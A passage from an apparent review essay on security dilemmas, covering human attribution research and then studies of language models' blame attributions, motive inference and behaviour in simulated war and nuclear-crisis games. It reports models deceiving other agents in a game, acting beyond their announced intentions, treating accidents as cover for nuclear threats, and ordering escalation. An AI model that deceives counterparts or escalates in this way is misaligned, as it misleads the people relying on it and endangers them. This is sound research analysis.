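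The Chinese result is a little surprising, because research on culture and attribution has mostly found that people in East Asia pay more attention to circumstances than Americans do. For example, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found in 1994 that an American newspaper tended to explain murders by the killer's character, while a Chinese-language one gave more weight to the killer's situation. Evidently, people who habitually notice circumstances can still fail to notice a rival's fear.

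Many scholars, including Jervis, have hoped that taking the other side's perspective would help. In the experiments, it changed which policies people supported, but often towards escalation. According to the summary in *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024), the same action by the other country could lead to either escalation or restraint, depending on what the respondent already believed about that country. An American who thinks China wants to drive the United States out of Asia can vividly imagine how an American patrol appears from Beijing and conclude that China is looking for a way to get rid of it. Quek summarises the study as showing that perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

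Landau-Wells tested whether people who try to understand someone else's fears get them right. She asked half of her 839 American participants why they considered either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and had them rate nine kinds of possible harm. The others had to guess how people worried about the issue would answer. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had given. On average, the guessers were accurate more often than random answers would have been, but only because of those who themselves thought the issue dangerous. The rest were accurate less often than random answers would have been, although their wrong guesses were closer to the range. They seem to have tried, but with a mistaken idea of what worried people think.

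Shared politics did not explain the difference, and thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help. This is discouraging for security dilemmas, where the two sides disagree about whether something is dangerous. Acheson did not think the American advance threatened China, so judging by this result, a sincere effort to imagine Chinese fears might not have helped him much. But the study's participants had only a questionnaire to work from, while an official can read what the other government has written, or ask.

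Other attempts to make people less suspicious have also had limited success. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed Chinese and Americans in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that should calm them: the possibility of telling offensive from defensive forces, trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the dilemma affects both sides. None easily reduced the sense of threat. Casler and Groves had a more encouraging result in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*. Seeing issues from other states' perspectives increased support for international agreements, though party loyalty undercut the effect. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for American security officials, Abbe (2026) warns that perspective-taking has its own biases and can amplify a conflict.

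Diplomats and generals may think more carefully than survey respondents, but the difference is probably smaller than one would hope. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much the two differ. He and three colleagues also ran large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, including the tendency to see actions as intentional.

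A sense of their own country's power can also make people see more threat. Caleb Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, reports this effect from experiments in China and the United States. In American diplomatic records from the Cold War, he found that officials' sense of American power was associated with greater fear of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If this is right, a state that builds up its arms to feel safer may end up more afraid, even before its neighbour responds.

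### When leaders see too little hostility

The British appeasers of the 1930s and Israeli leaders in 1973 made the opposite mistake, reading hostile moves as defensive. Jervis reports that Israeli leaders believed Egypt feared an attack, which gave them an innocent explanation for Egyptian preparations. They had considered how their own army looked to the other side, as critics of Acheson wish he had done. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Jervis attributes the Israeli view, like the British one, partly to the lessons of earlier wars.

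Fear of starting a spiral can leave a country exposed. In spring 1941 Stalin received repeated warnings of a German invasion but held his commanders back from measures that might provoke Hitler. The attack in June caught much of the Soviet army unprepared. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) lists failing to prepare for war, or to try to deter the enemy, among the ways misperception leads to war.

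The belief that one's own character is obvious can also make deterrence fail instead of starting a spiral. Before Pearl Harbor, many Japanese leaders expected the United States to fight a limited war and then accept Japanese control of East Asia. According to Jervis, American leaders would have found this view almost too unrealistic to consider. They knew their own outlook so well that they saw no need to explain it to Tokyo.

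It is hard to say whether states more often overestimate or underestimate each other's hostility. When a state underestimates an enemy, an attack exposes the mistake. A state that arms against a peaceful neighbour may never discover its error, because it can always credit its weapons for the peace. This suggests that overestimates are more common than the record shows. But the record is also skewed because scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships. Jervis concedes that little is known about whether friendly states read each other accurately, and he suspects that they stay at peace more out of routine than because they understand each other.

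Some of the suspicion may also be useful. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that people who decide intuitively tend towards retaliation and the deterrence model, while people who think carefully tend towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes a time-pressure experiment and the language American officials used during the Cold War. They argue that this intuition evolved because standing firm solved problems for our ancestors, though that does not show that it suits governments with nuclear weapons.

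### When a suspicious reading is an error

Shortly after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the existing order. He was right, and most of the military officials he argued with were wrong. He explained that he "knew the Germans better". Jervis doubts that Vansittart had better evidence or reasoned more carefully than his opponents. Whether someone judges a rival's intentions correctly therefore doesn't establish how well they reasoned.

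A suspicious reading of a rival is biased if it departs from what the evidence and a reasonable starting estimate warrant, not merely if the rival turns out to be peaceful. In the example based on Kydd's model, seeing new weapons should raise an observer's mistrust from 20% to 50%. If the builder was only frightened, the observer's increased mistrust is mistaken but not biased. An observer who jumped to 90% would be biased even if the builder was an expansionist.

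The conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate. With the same evidence, an analyst who starts at 10% should end at 31%, and one who starts at 40% should end at 73%. Both read the weapons correctly but disagree about the rival's history, its government, or how common expansionists are. States are too few and too different to settle such questions by counting.

Actions are an even less reliable guide to bias than beliefs. A security seeker with much to lose from a surprise attack may strike at 12% mistrust, as in the assurance game with *l* = 4. It would look paranoid, but it may have judged the rival accurately. Similarly, Chinese and American respondents can disagree about what an American patrol is for without either group being biased, because Americans may know things about their own government that the Chinese have no reason to believe.

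We can spot some errors without knowing the rival's true intentions. One is reading both arms cuts and arms increases as hostile, as Dulles may have done. Another is never considering that the rival may have misread you, as with the agent that went to 53% when it should have stopped at 37%.

A long series of judgements also shows how often an analyst is right. If a rival that an analyst called "probably aggressive" turns out to be peaceful, this proves very little, because "probably" allows for exceptions. It takes many cases to check whether an analyst who says 90% is right about nine times in ten, and governments seldom face the same situation often enough to do so.

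The check also requires knowing the right answer. Jones and Harris knew that the instructor had supposedly assigned the essays, and Landau-Wells had her worried participants' own answers. Historians often have nothing comparable. Jervis warns that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even when every record is open, and that some leaders have no definite view of a rival until they have acted and need one to justify what they did. Historians still dispute Germany's aims before 1914.

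The motives of current governments are even harder to judge. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis asks whether states seek nuclear weapons mainly for security (in large part against the United States), for status, or for domestic political reasons. He also considers the argument that motives matter less than what a country does once it has the weapons. A state that wanted them in order to expand might have to become more careful, because it is now a potential target for a nuclear attack.

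## How language models explain the behaviour of others

In the tests so far, language models judged a failure more harshly as auditors than as the agent that failed. One might expect them to explain behaviour as people do, because they learned from text that people wrote, but they were more charitable than people about a whistleblower's motives. None of these tests involved a rival that could harm the model or its owner.

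### Who gets the blame for a failure

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases known from psychology, including the fundamental attribution error. They described a controversial action and cast the model either as the person who had taken it or as an observer. The model then chose between an explanation from character and one from circumstances on a seven-point scale. A model that always explained its own action by circumstances and the other person's by character would score 1, and a model whose role made no difference would score 0. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, averaged 0.18, which is fairly weak compared with its 0.60 on anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. The test's name is misleading, because it measured the actor-observer asymmetry, not the fundamental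 attribution error.

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models explain the failures of AI agents. They used GPT-5.1 to write 200 records of failed tasks where either party could have caused the failure, such as a vague request that led to bad code. In half of the records a person had instructed an agent, and in the other half one agent had planned the work and another had carried it out. Each model saw every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. Each time it chose between an internal cause (the agent's own mistake) and an external one, such as unclear instructions.

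The table gives the results for the 100 records with two agents. "Asymmetry" means the model blamed circumstances when it played the agent and blamed the agent when it played the auditor. "Reverse" means the opposite.

| Model | Asymmetry | Reverse | Blames the agent when playing the agent | Blames the agent when playing the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 3% | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 10% | 43% | 56% |
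| GPT-5-mini | 23% | 5% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 8% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 3% | 35% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 25% | 4% | 32% | 53% |

The reverse rate matters because models don't always give the same answer twice, especially to questions designed to be ambiguous. If the role had no effect, an undecided model's two answers would still differ sometimes, but about equally often in each direction. The reverse rate is therefore a rough estimate of how often indecision alone would make the answers differ in the other direction. Subtracting it leaves an effect of between 13 and 26 percentage points. GPT-5 has the smallest gap, and indecision would produce a split as lopsided as its 23 to 10 only about 4% of the time.

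The role clearly sways the answer, but the test can't establish which answer is wrong, since the records have no correct one. An auditor's job is to look for faults, so a model that finds more of them in that role may just be doing what the prompt asked. The test also forced the model to pick a side. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (November 2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B. Pairs of players shared credit for a good outcome or blame for a bad one, and could answer on a scale. Among people, the partner who had played it safer claimed 47% of the credit but accepted only 30% of the blame. The safer agents took 43% of both. The agents chose the midpoint on 74% of trials. A model inclined to answer "half and half" can't do so in Li and colleagues' test, so its role may be enough to tip it to one side.

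When the other party was a person, the models mostly blamed the agent, whichever role the models played. GPT-5.1 did so in 94 of 100 records, which left an asymmetry of only 5%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are less biased. But GPT-5.1 was no better than GPT-5-mini when both parties were agents, and a model that blames the agent nearly every time can't vary its answers much between roles. Deference to human users would explain the result at least as well as better judgement, and it would not help two agents working for rival companies.

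### Training the asymmetry away

To train a model to assign blame correctly, Li and colleagues needed failures whose cause they knew. They used tasks in which one program fetches documents and a model answers a question from them. A wrong answer was the model's fault if the documents contained the necessary evidence, and had an external cause if they didn't. GPT-5.1 then wrote two examples of reasoning for each question, one from the position of a defensive agent and one from that of a critical reviewer. In three steps, it gave the role's first reaction, checked it against the evidence and settled on a verdict, which had to be the same in both examples. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on these examples, then rewarded it for following the three steps, reaching the right verdict and answering the question correctly.

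After training, the asymmetry on financial questions fell from 22.7% to 5.4%, and the share of correct verdicts rose from 50% to 71%. On database queries, the asymmetry fell from 22.2% to 10.2%. Prompting the untrained model to use the three steps also helped, but less. Training also reduced Qwen3-4B's asymmetry on the ambiguous records with two agents, from 29% to 11%.

When training left out the reward for the right verdict, the asymmetry was 16.8% on financial questions and 27.2% on database queries, which is worse than before training. The remedy therefore depends heavily on knowing the true cause of each failure, and nobody has several thousand military build-ups labelled with the builder's real intentions. The carry-over to ambiguous records gives some hope that a model could learn the habit in one field and use it in another, although those records were still about failed tasks.

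In a simulated sales negotiation, Li and colleagues found that giving the seller a critical reviewer lowered its total profit from $157 to $135, while the three-step method raised it to $168. Pairing a suspicious analyst with a sympathetic one may likewise produce indecision unless someone has a way to decide between them.

### Blame by nationality and other groups

In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) gave models 140,000 prompts about people who succeed or fail at something, such as a maths competition, and whose names suggest their gender, nationality, race or religion. The model attributes each outcome to effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. The smallest of the three main models, Aya-Expanse-8B, mostly chose difficulty and luck, whereas Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort. Raj and colleagues describe this as a difference between small and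 large models, though the three also come from different developers. If the pattern holds generally, more capable models may pay less attention to circumstances, and so may be less likely to notice that a rival is acting out of fear.

The models also tended to attribute the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to the people themselves. An AI adviser on foreign policy would always know which country it was assessing, so a difference by nationality could affect all of its assessments. Raj and colleagues caution that their prompts have no correct answers and that they used names as a stand-in for identity. Explaining why a Russian student failed an exam is also very different from explaining why Russia has moved its troops.

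### The motives of a whistleblower

An agent that misunderstands its instructions has not shown hostility. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked about motives directly. In their scenario, a physician called Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. He either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model answers as a member of the public and rates, from 1 to 6, how far Dr Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm or humiliate someone. Wu and Shi compared its ratings with those of two groups of 125 and 742 people.

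When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Google's open model Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did, his self-interest about one point lower, and his wish to harm between half a point and one point lower. Four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) were charitable in the same ways, rating a wish to harm between 0.08 and 1.71 points lower than people did. Wu and Dreher had already found this pattern in five other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, 2026). Those models' judgements of the physician's character closely tracked people's, so comparing only judgements of character would have missed the difference in the motives the models attributed to him.

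The models' explanations were not charitable to everyone. For example, Gemma attributed Dr Bauer's silence less to duty and concern for others than people did.

Rating scales suggest ideas to respondents, so Wu and Shi also looked at free-text answers. In an earlier study, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and explained in their own words why he reported it or kept quiet. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the story's four endings. The table shows how often the answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. In every row, this was most common when Stephan went to a newspaper.

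| Who answered | Answers that mention a wish to harm |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5–16.3% |
| Gemma, same scenario | 0–1% |
| Gemma, with an added sentence about moving an armchair | 0–7% |
| Gemma, with an added sentence about a grudge | 55–93% |

Gemma can evidently attribute malice, but only when given a reason. No human participants read the version with the grudge, so we don't know whether 55–93% is an overreaction.

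### Whether the model hides its suspicions

Gemma might have suspected a grudge without mentioning it, perhaps because its training discouraged it from accusing people who report fraud. Wu and Shi checked by comparing Gemma's answers with its internal state. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a word. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to detect one thing. Wu and Shi fitted a probe for each motive, using short texts that describe everyday events and state why someone acted. They put the probes' readings and Gemma's ratings on the same scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state an opposite motive.

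| Motive | Told the compliance office: probe | Told the compliance office: rating | Told the authorities: probe | Told the authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings of self-interest and the wish to harm match the probe's readings within the margin of error, so there is no sign of hidden suspicion. Gemma's ratings of duty and concern for others are far above the probe's readings. The probe does respond to malice, as its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the scenario said outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague.

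A probe can detect only what it was fitted to detect, so Gemma may encode suspicion in some other form. Wu and Shi also examined the internal state of only one fairly small model, because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations. But if the result holds more widely, an official could take a model's low estimate of hostility as an honest report of its internal state, though they would have reason to give less weight to its praise for a rival's good intentions.

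Wu and Shi also made Gemma more suspicious by adding to its activations the difference between its activations on texts about harm and on texts about concern or duty. At the right strength, this raised its average rating of a wish to harm to the human level, but it also raised its ratings of self-interest and concern for others. A government that finds its AI adviser too trusting could try something similar, but might change more than it meant to.

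A language model that explains behaviour more charitably than people do is not necessarily wrong. Dr Bauer is fictional, so there is no true motive to check the explanations against, and people may be too cynical about whistleblowers.

### How blame and charity fit together

Li and colleagues' internal cause is a mistake, so a model can blame an agent for a bad plan without attributing harmful intent to it. The events also differ, since a failed task is a bad outcome but most people approve of reporting fraud. Malle's review of the human studies found that people explain good and bad events differently. The auditor was also doing a job, while the respondents to Wu and Shi's survey were only giving an impression. Nobody has run both tests on the same event, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

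Suppose Birch's managers ask a model why Alder's agent kept the old login. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model acting as Birch's auditor would tend to blame a flaw in Alder's agent and overlook the intruders that Alder was worried about. Wu and Shi's results suggest that it would not suspect ill will unless the prompt gave it a reason to. But questions about a rival usually include such a reason. The managers might mention that the two companies are bidding for the same contract, or that Alder once poached their staff, and either detail could have the same effect as the grudge.

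Wu and Shi tried a sentence that made the two physicians rivals for a post. It raised Gemma's rating of Dr Bauer's self-interest by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the probe's reading by only 0.03, with a wide margin of error. Gemma's answer may have changed more than the internal state behind it.

If models respond to rival states as Gemma did to the grudge, two officials could give the same model the same satellite images and get opposite assessments, because one of them mentioned an old border dispute. Such a model would start with little mistrust, which helps to keep the peace, but whoever wrote the briefing would strongly influence how mistrustful it became.

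This is a guess from studies that lack the main features of a security dilemma. Dr Bauer's rival was his colleague, and neither man could threaten the model or the people it worked for. The scenario leaves out Dr Bauer's motive, but he isn't hiding it, whereas a government planning an attack would. Nobody in these studies becomes more dangerous over time, so they offer no evidence about how a model would interpret new warships or a new data centre.

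### Counterparts labelled as AI

No published test appears to show models the same ambiguous act, attribute it to a person in one version and to an AI system in another, and ask about the motive. Since 2025, several experiments have changed the label on a counterpart, but they measured something other than the motive models inferred.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured trust by counting how often 12 open models adopted a wrong answer on which seven other participants agreed. Models did so 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, and 17.4% when the prompt described them as AI assistants. The rate was 11.8% when it described them as human, which was not a significant drop. But models trusted AI systems from another family less, adopting the wrong answer only 6.9% of the time when it came from GPT models. A meaningless label had an even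 larger effect, with models assigned to Group Blue following Group Green only 4.2% of the time.

Ignoring the outsiders helped because they were wrong, but the models would presumably discount a correct answer too. When a lone outsider gave the right answer against a majority from the model's own group, the models sided with the majority 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%. This is a bad sign for reassurance between agents built on different models. But most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering, as today's leading models usually do.

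Models also favour their own group when they share out rewards. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them split points between recipients. The favouritism vanished when the prompt said that the other group was human. As with the blame for failed tasks, the agents showed restraint towards people but not towards other agents.

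Models can also judge a counterpart less favourably when it is labelled as an AI. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 models judged literary passages and chose the AI-written one 49.4% of the time without labels, but 64.1% of the time when labels wrongly credited it to a human.

*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to the question of intentions because it uses a game in which a player must guess how another will behave. The model sends some money, the amount triples, and the other player may return part of it. The experiment gave a prosocial and an antisocial version of a model the same record of ten exchanges in which the other player had reciprocated. The antisocial version sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant, while the prosocial version sent about $8.60 to each. Differences like this between models might be enough to make agents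 from two developers start with quite different levels of mistrust. Small changes in wording can matter too. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four models changed how much they cooperated when the prompt said that they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent".

Other experiments record whether agents believe each other. In *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent knows which room is deadly. When that agent disclosed the danger, at least one of the others still entered the room in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of all other runs. Some agents openly doubted honest warnings. They appear to have misread a well-meant act, but their doubts may have been reasonable given how often informed agents deceived the others. Informed agents running on Claude models did so in 59% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and those running on GPT models did so in 6% to 90%.

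Agents in *Trilemma* (2026) act for colleagues in a workplace and sometimes doubt what another agent says, most often its claims about what someone said or agreed to earlier. In 62 runs, an agent acting for one data scientist also considered whether the other data scientist was secretly avoiding a colleague called Bob, usually because its own employee was. Reasoning from one's own case works well if the two sides are alike, so two security seekers that did this would be right to trust each other, but a security seeker would trust an expansionist rival too much.

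A direct test of how language models interpret a rival's build-up would not be hard to run. The prompts could describe the same build-up several times, changing only whether the builder is a person, a company or an AI agent, and whether the language model is the builder or its neighbour. The test would reveal more if the prompts left out the proportions of each kind of rival, because a capable language model given those proportions, as in the example based on Kydd's model, would probably calculate the right level of mistrust.

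## How language models behave in simulated security dilemmas

Language models often go to war in simulations, but usually under rules that reward attacking or prompts that describe the rival as hostile. This makes it hard to tell whether a model misread its rival or responded to those rules or prompts.

### Four models and 320 short games

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of the same model play a game in which two agents simultaneously choose each round to attack or do nothing. The first attack ends the game. If nobody attacks, it stops after ten rounds, though the agents know only that its length is uncertain. Three variations added a third agent, told the agents that there would be exactly ten rounds, or let them send public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times. The table shows how many games ended in war.

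| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Each round of the game Chupilkin calls a security dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma, because the prompt ranks attacking a peaceful rival above mutual peace. GPT-5 explained that attacking immediately would bring the best outcome if the others held back and avoid the worst if they didn't. Under these rules, fear and greed would lead a model to the same choice. The agents also had almost nothing to misread. Of the 52 wars in the basic game, 51 began in round one, before either agent had done anything. Because the first attack ended the game, no agent had to interpret a hostile move.

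The game's uncertain length can make peace the better choice. Suppose that attacking a peaceful rival is worth 3, a round of peace 2, a mutual attack 1 and being the only victim 0. If payoffs add up, two rounds of peace are worth more than one successful attack. An agent that expects the game to last would rather keep the peace with a peaceful rival, so the game as a whole becomes an assurance game. Claude Sonnet reasoned much like this and never attacked in the basic version. The prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs add up or how long the game might last, so part of the gap between Sonnet's 0% and GPT-5's 95% may come from different guesses about the rules. When the agents knew that round ten was the last, restraint in that round could not preserve any later peace, which gave them a reason to attack in round nine, and so on back to the start. Under that condition, Sonnet went to war in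 all 20 games.

There were 34 wars when agents could send messages, compared with 52 in the basic game. The whole reduction came in the first round, where wars fell from 51 to 33, even though messages only reached the other agent in the following round. The prospect of a conversation seems to have made the models more patient, perhaps because it made the game look like one that players are supposed to solve together.

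War may also be common in these games because nobody can punish an attacker once the game is over. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds without knowing when it would end. They could talk, and a defection did not stop the game. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. Behavior also varies among models from the same developer. GPT-5 was the most warlike model in Chupilkin's games, but *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results.

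### Games in which both sides prefer peace

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 assurance games. They used GPT-5.1 to write the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and to check that each one fitted its game. In each scenario, the model makes a single choice without knowing the other side's. The table shows how often selected models chose what was best for the two sides combined.

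| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

An agent that cared only about its own payoff would cooperate more often in the assurance games than in the prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash fits this pattern, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemmas. This may be because the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma, such as racing ahead with autonomous weapons while a rival holds back, looks plainly wrong, whereas the uncooperative option in an assurance game can look like ordinary caution.

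Two copies of GPT-5.2 often ended up in an outcome that neither wanted, though neither had misread anything, presumably because each doubted that the other would cooperate. However, many of these scenarios are not about conflict. In some, for example, the models choose whether to adopt a safety practice that works only if others adopt it too. When Cobben and colleagues changed the rules to encourage cooperation, adding a mediator helped most.

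### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

The simulated crises in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* come closer to the spiral model because each player has to predict what its rival will do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

Every turn has three stages. The model first assesses the situation and its rival's credibility, then forecasts the rival's next action. Finally, it announces what it intends to do, which Payne calls the signal, and chooses what it will actually do, which may differ. Both sides act at the same time and see each other's signal and action only afterwards.

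The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see. A full-scale conventional assault is 80, a first limited use of nuclear weapons is 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. With these numbers, he could measure how far each forecast was from the rival's action.

| Model | Average size of error | Average direction | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
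|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | overrated aggression by 6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | underrated aggression by 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | overrated aggression by 55 | 51% | 8% |

Jervis thought that leaders overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. In these simulations, only Gemini clearly overestimated it, and Payne suggests that this may explain its aggressive play. GPT-5.2 underestimated hostility. When Claude repeatedly and deliberately went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration".

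These averages need careful reading because the scale is uneven and the forecasts cover actions, not motives. A border incursion and all-out conventional war are 50 points apart, while the last two nuclear threats are 100 points apart, so a few large misses can outweigh many small ones. A model could also predict a missile deployment exactly and still misjudge whether fear or greed motivated it, which is the mistake that matters in the spiral model.

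Even Gemini, the model most inclined to expect the worst, sometimes underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would escalate. In the last turn of one game, it expected GPT-5.2 to launch an all-out conventional attack, worth 100 points. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, worth 725 points, and a random accident turned this into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

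### Accidents that the rival could not recognise

The game was designed to produce accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The model learned that this was an accident, but its rival saw only the harsher action. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

Accidents could happen only to a player that had already taken a step at least as serious as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Accidents made hostile moves more hostile but never made a peaceful move look hostile. That second kind of error is the one that traps two security seekers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's games.

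The players could have explained their accidents in their public statements, but some that Payne quotes considered how accidents could help them instead. Claude wrote that an accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear threats. After its own accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now see GPT-5.2 as willing to escalate unpredictably.

Players in this tournament often had good reason to discount reassuring signals from Claude and Gemini. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at medium stakes, which included the first nuclear threats, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Across all levels, Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

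### Recognising a spiral and escalating anyway

In the fourth turn of a game against Gemini in which each side had reason to fear a first strike, Claude wrote of a "classic security dilemma spiral" and then chose to de-escalate. In a game against a copy of itself, it again recognised an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and wrote that any further escalation risked catastrophe, but it ordered a campaign of several nuclear strikes.

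Claude explained the second choice using the deterrence model's view of concessions, saying that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It had accepted the spiral model's account of how the crisis arose but the deterrence model's advice about what to do. It appears to have taken that advice from the prompt, since the scenario included a warning to the established power that backing down would trigger challenges around the world.

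GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and lost all four that it played against the other models. Its rivals rated its resolve as highly credible 51% of the time, the highest share for any of the three models, but what they believed was its promise of restraint. In one game GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude probably saw "restraint as weakness", then went on holding back. Claude noted that each retreat undermined GPT-5.2's threats. This closely resembles the deterrence model's account of an expansionist and a defender.

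Restraint was safe for GPT-5.2 when it played a copy of itself. The game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory. A deadline ended this restraint. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline against other models, partly because its earlier restraint had led them to predict more of it, leaving them unprepared for the change.

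However, the game's rules favour the deterrence model. In each turn the side that escalates further gains territory, one side's gain is the other's loss, and a large enough lead wins the game. Players get nothing extra for a peace that suits both sides, so they gain by pushing a restrained rival. In an assurance game, a security seeker that exploited GPT-5.2's restraint would lose the mutual restraint it most wanted.

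The tournament can't show how rivals respond to real concessions, because no model chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved giving something up. These ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating move that models made was to return to the starting positions, which they chose 6.9% of the time. Firmness did not work well, since rivals de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level.

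### How much hostility the prompts supplied

Each player received a profile of its leader and an intelligence assessment of its rival. The material was loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha's leader was young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak, while State Beta's was a cunning party veteran who liked dramatic gestures. Alpha's intelligence service rated the rival's appetite for risk as "dangerously high", and Beta's called Alpha "an imperialist power determined to maintain global hegemony". In one scenario, the player received intelligence that the rival might launch a massive nuclear strike within hours. In another, the rival was planning to overthrow the player's government.

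These briefings come close to describing each player's rival as expansionist, so a player that believed them could become hostile without misperceiving anything.

Payne considers the objection that the briefings shaped the models' behaviour. He answers that each model played both roles and kept its own style in either, and that the same briefings led to very different behaviour. This is a good reason to attribute the differences between models to the models themselves. But the briefings for both roles were hostile, so they could still explain the hostility the models had in common. Comparing these games with others that used neutral briefings would help to separate the effect of the briefings from that of the models.

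Some of the models' self-descriptions also came straight from the profiles. Gemini described its style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase from Beta's profile, and called it a tool that it used intentionally. The profile can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also played Beta and never treated unpredictability as a strategy.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how the details of a prompt affect models' advice. They asked eight models to advise real nuclear-armed states in 76 crisis scenarios, and asked each question five times. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Seven of the eight models recommended this most often when advising North Korea, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. For three models, the rate rose when the prompt added that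 the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.

Jensen and colleagues point out that different states might reasonably make different choices. But a model that associates North Korea with nuclear threats when advising North Korea may well expect such threats when advising South Korea, which would affect how it interprets an ambiguous missile test. The study did not test this. All five runs also agreed on only 43% of the questions, so an official who asks once could get advice that the same model would contradict if asked again.

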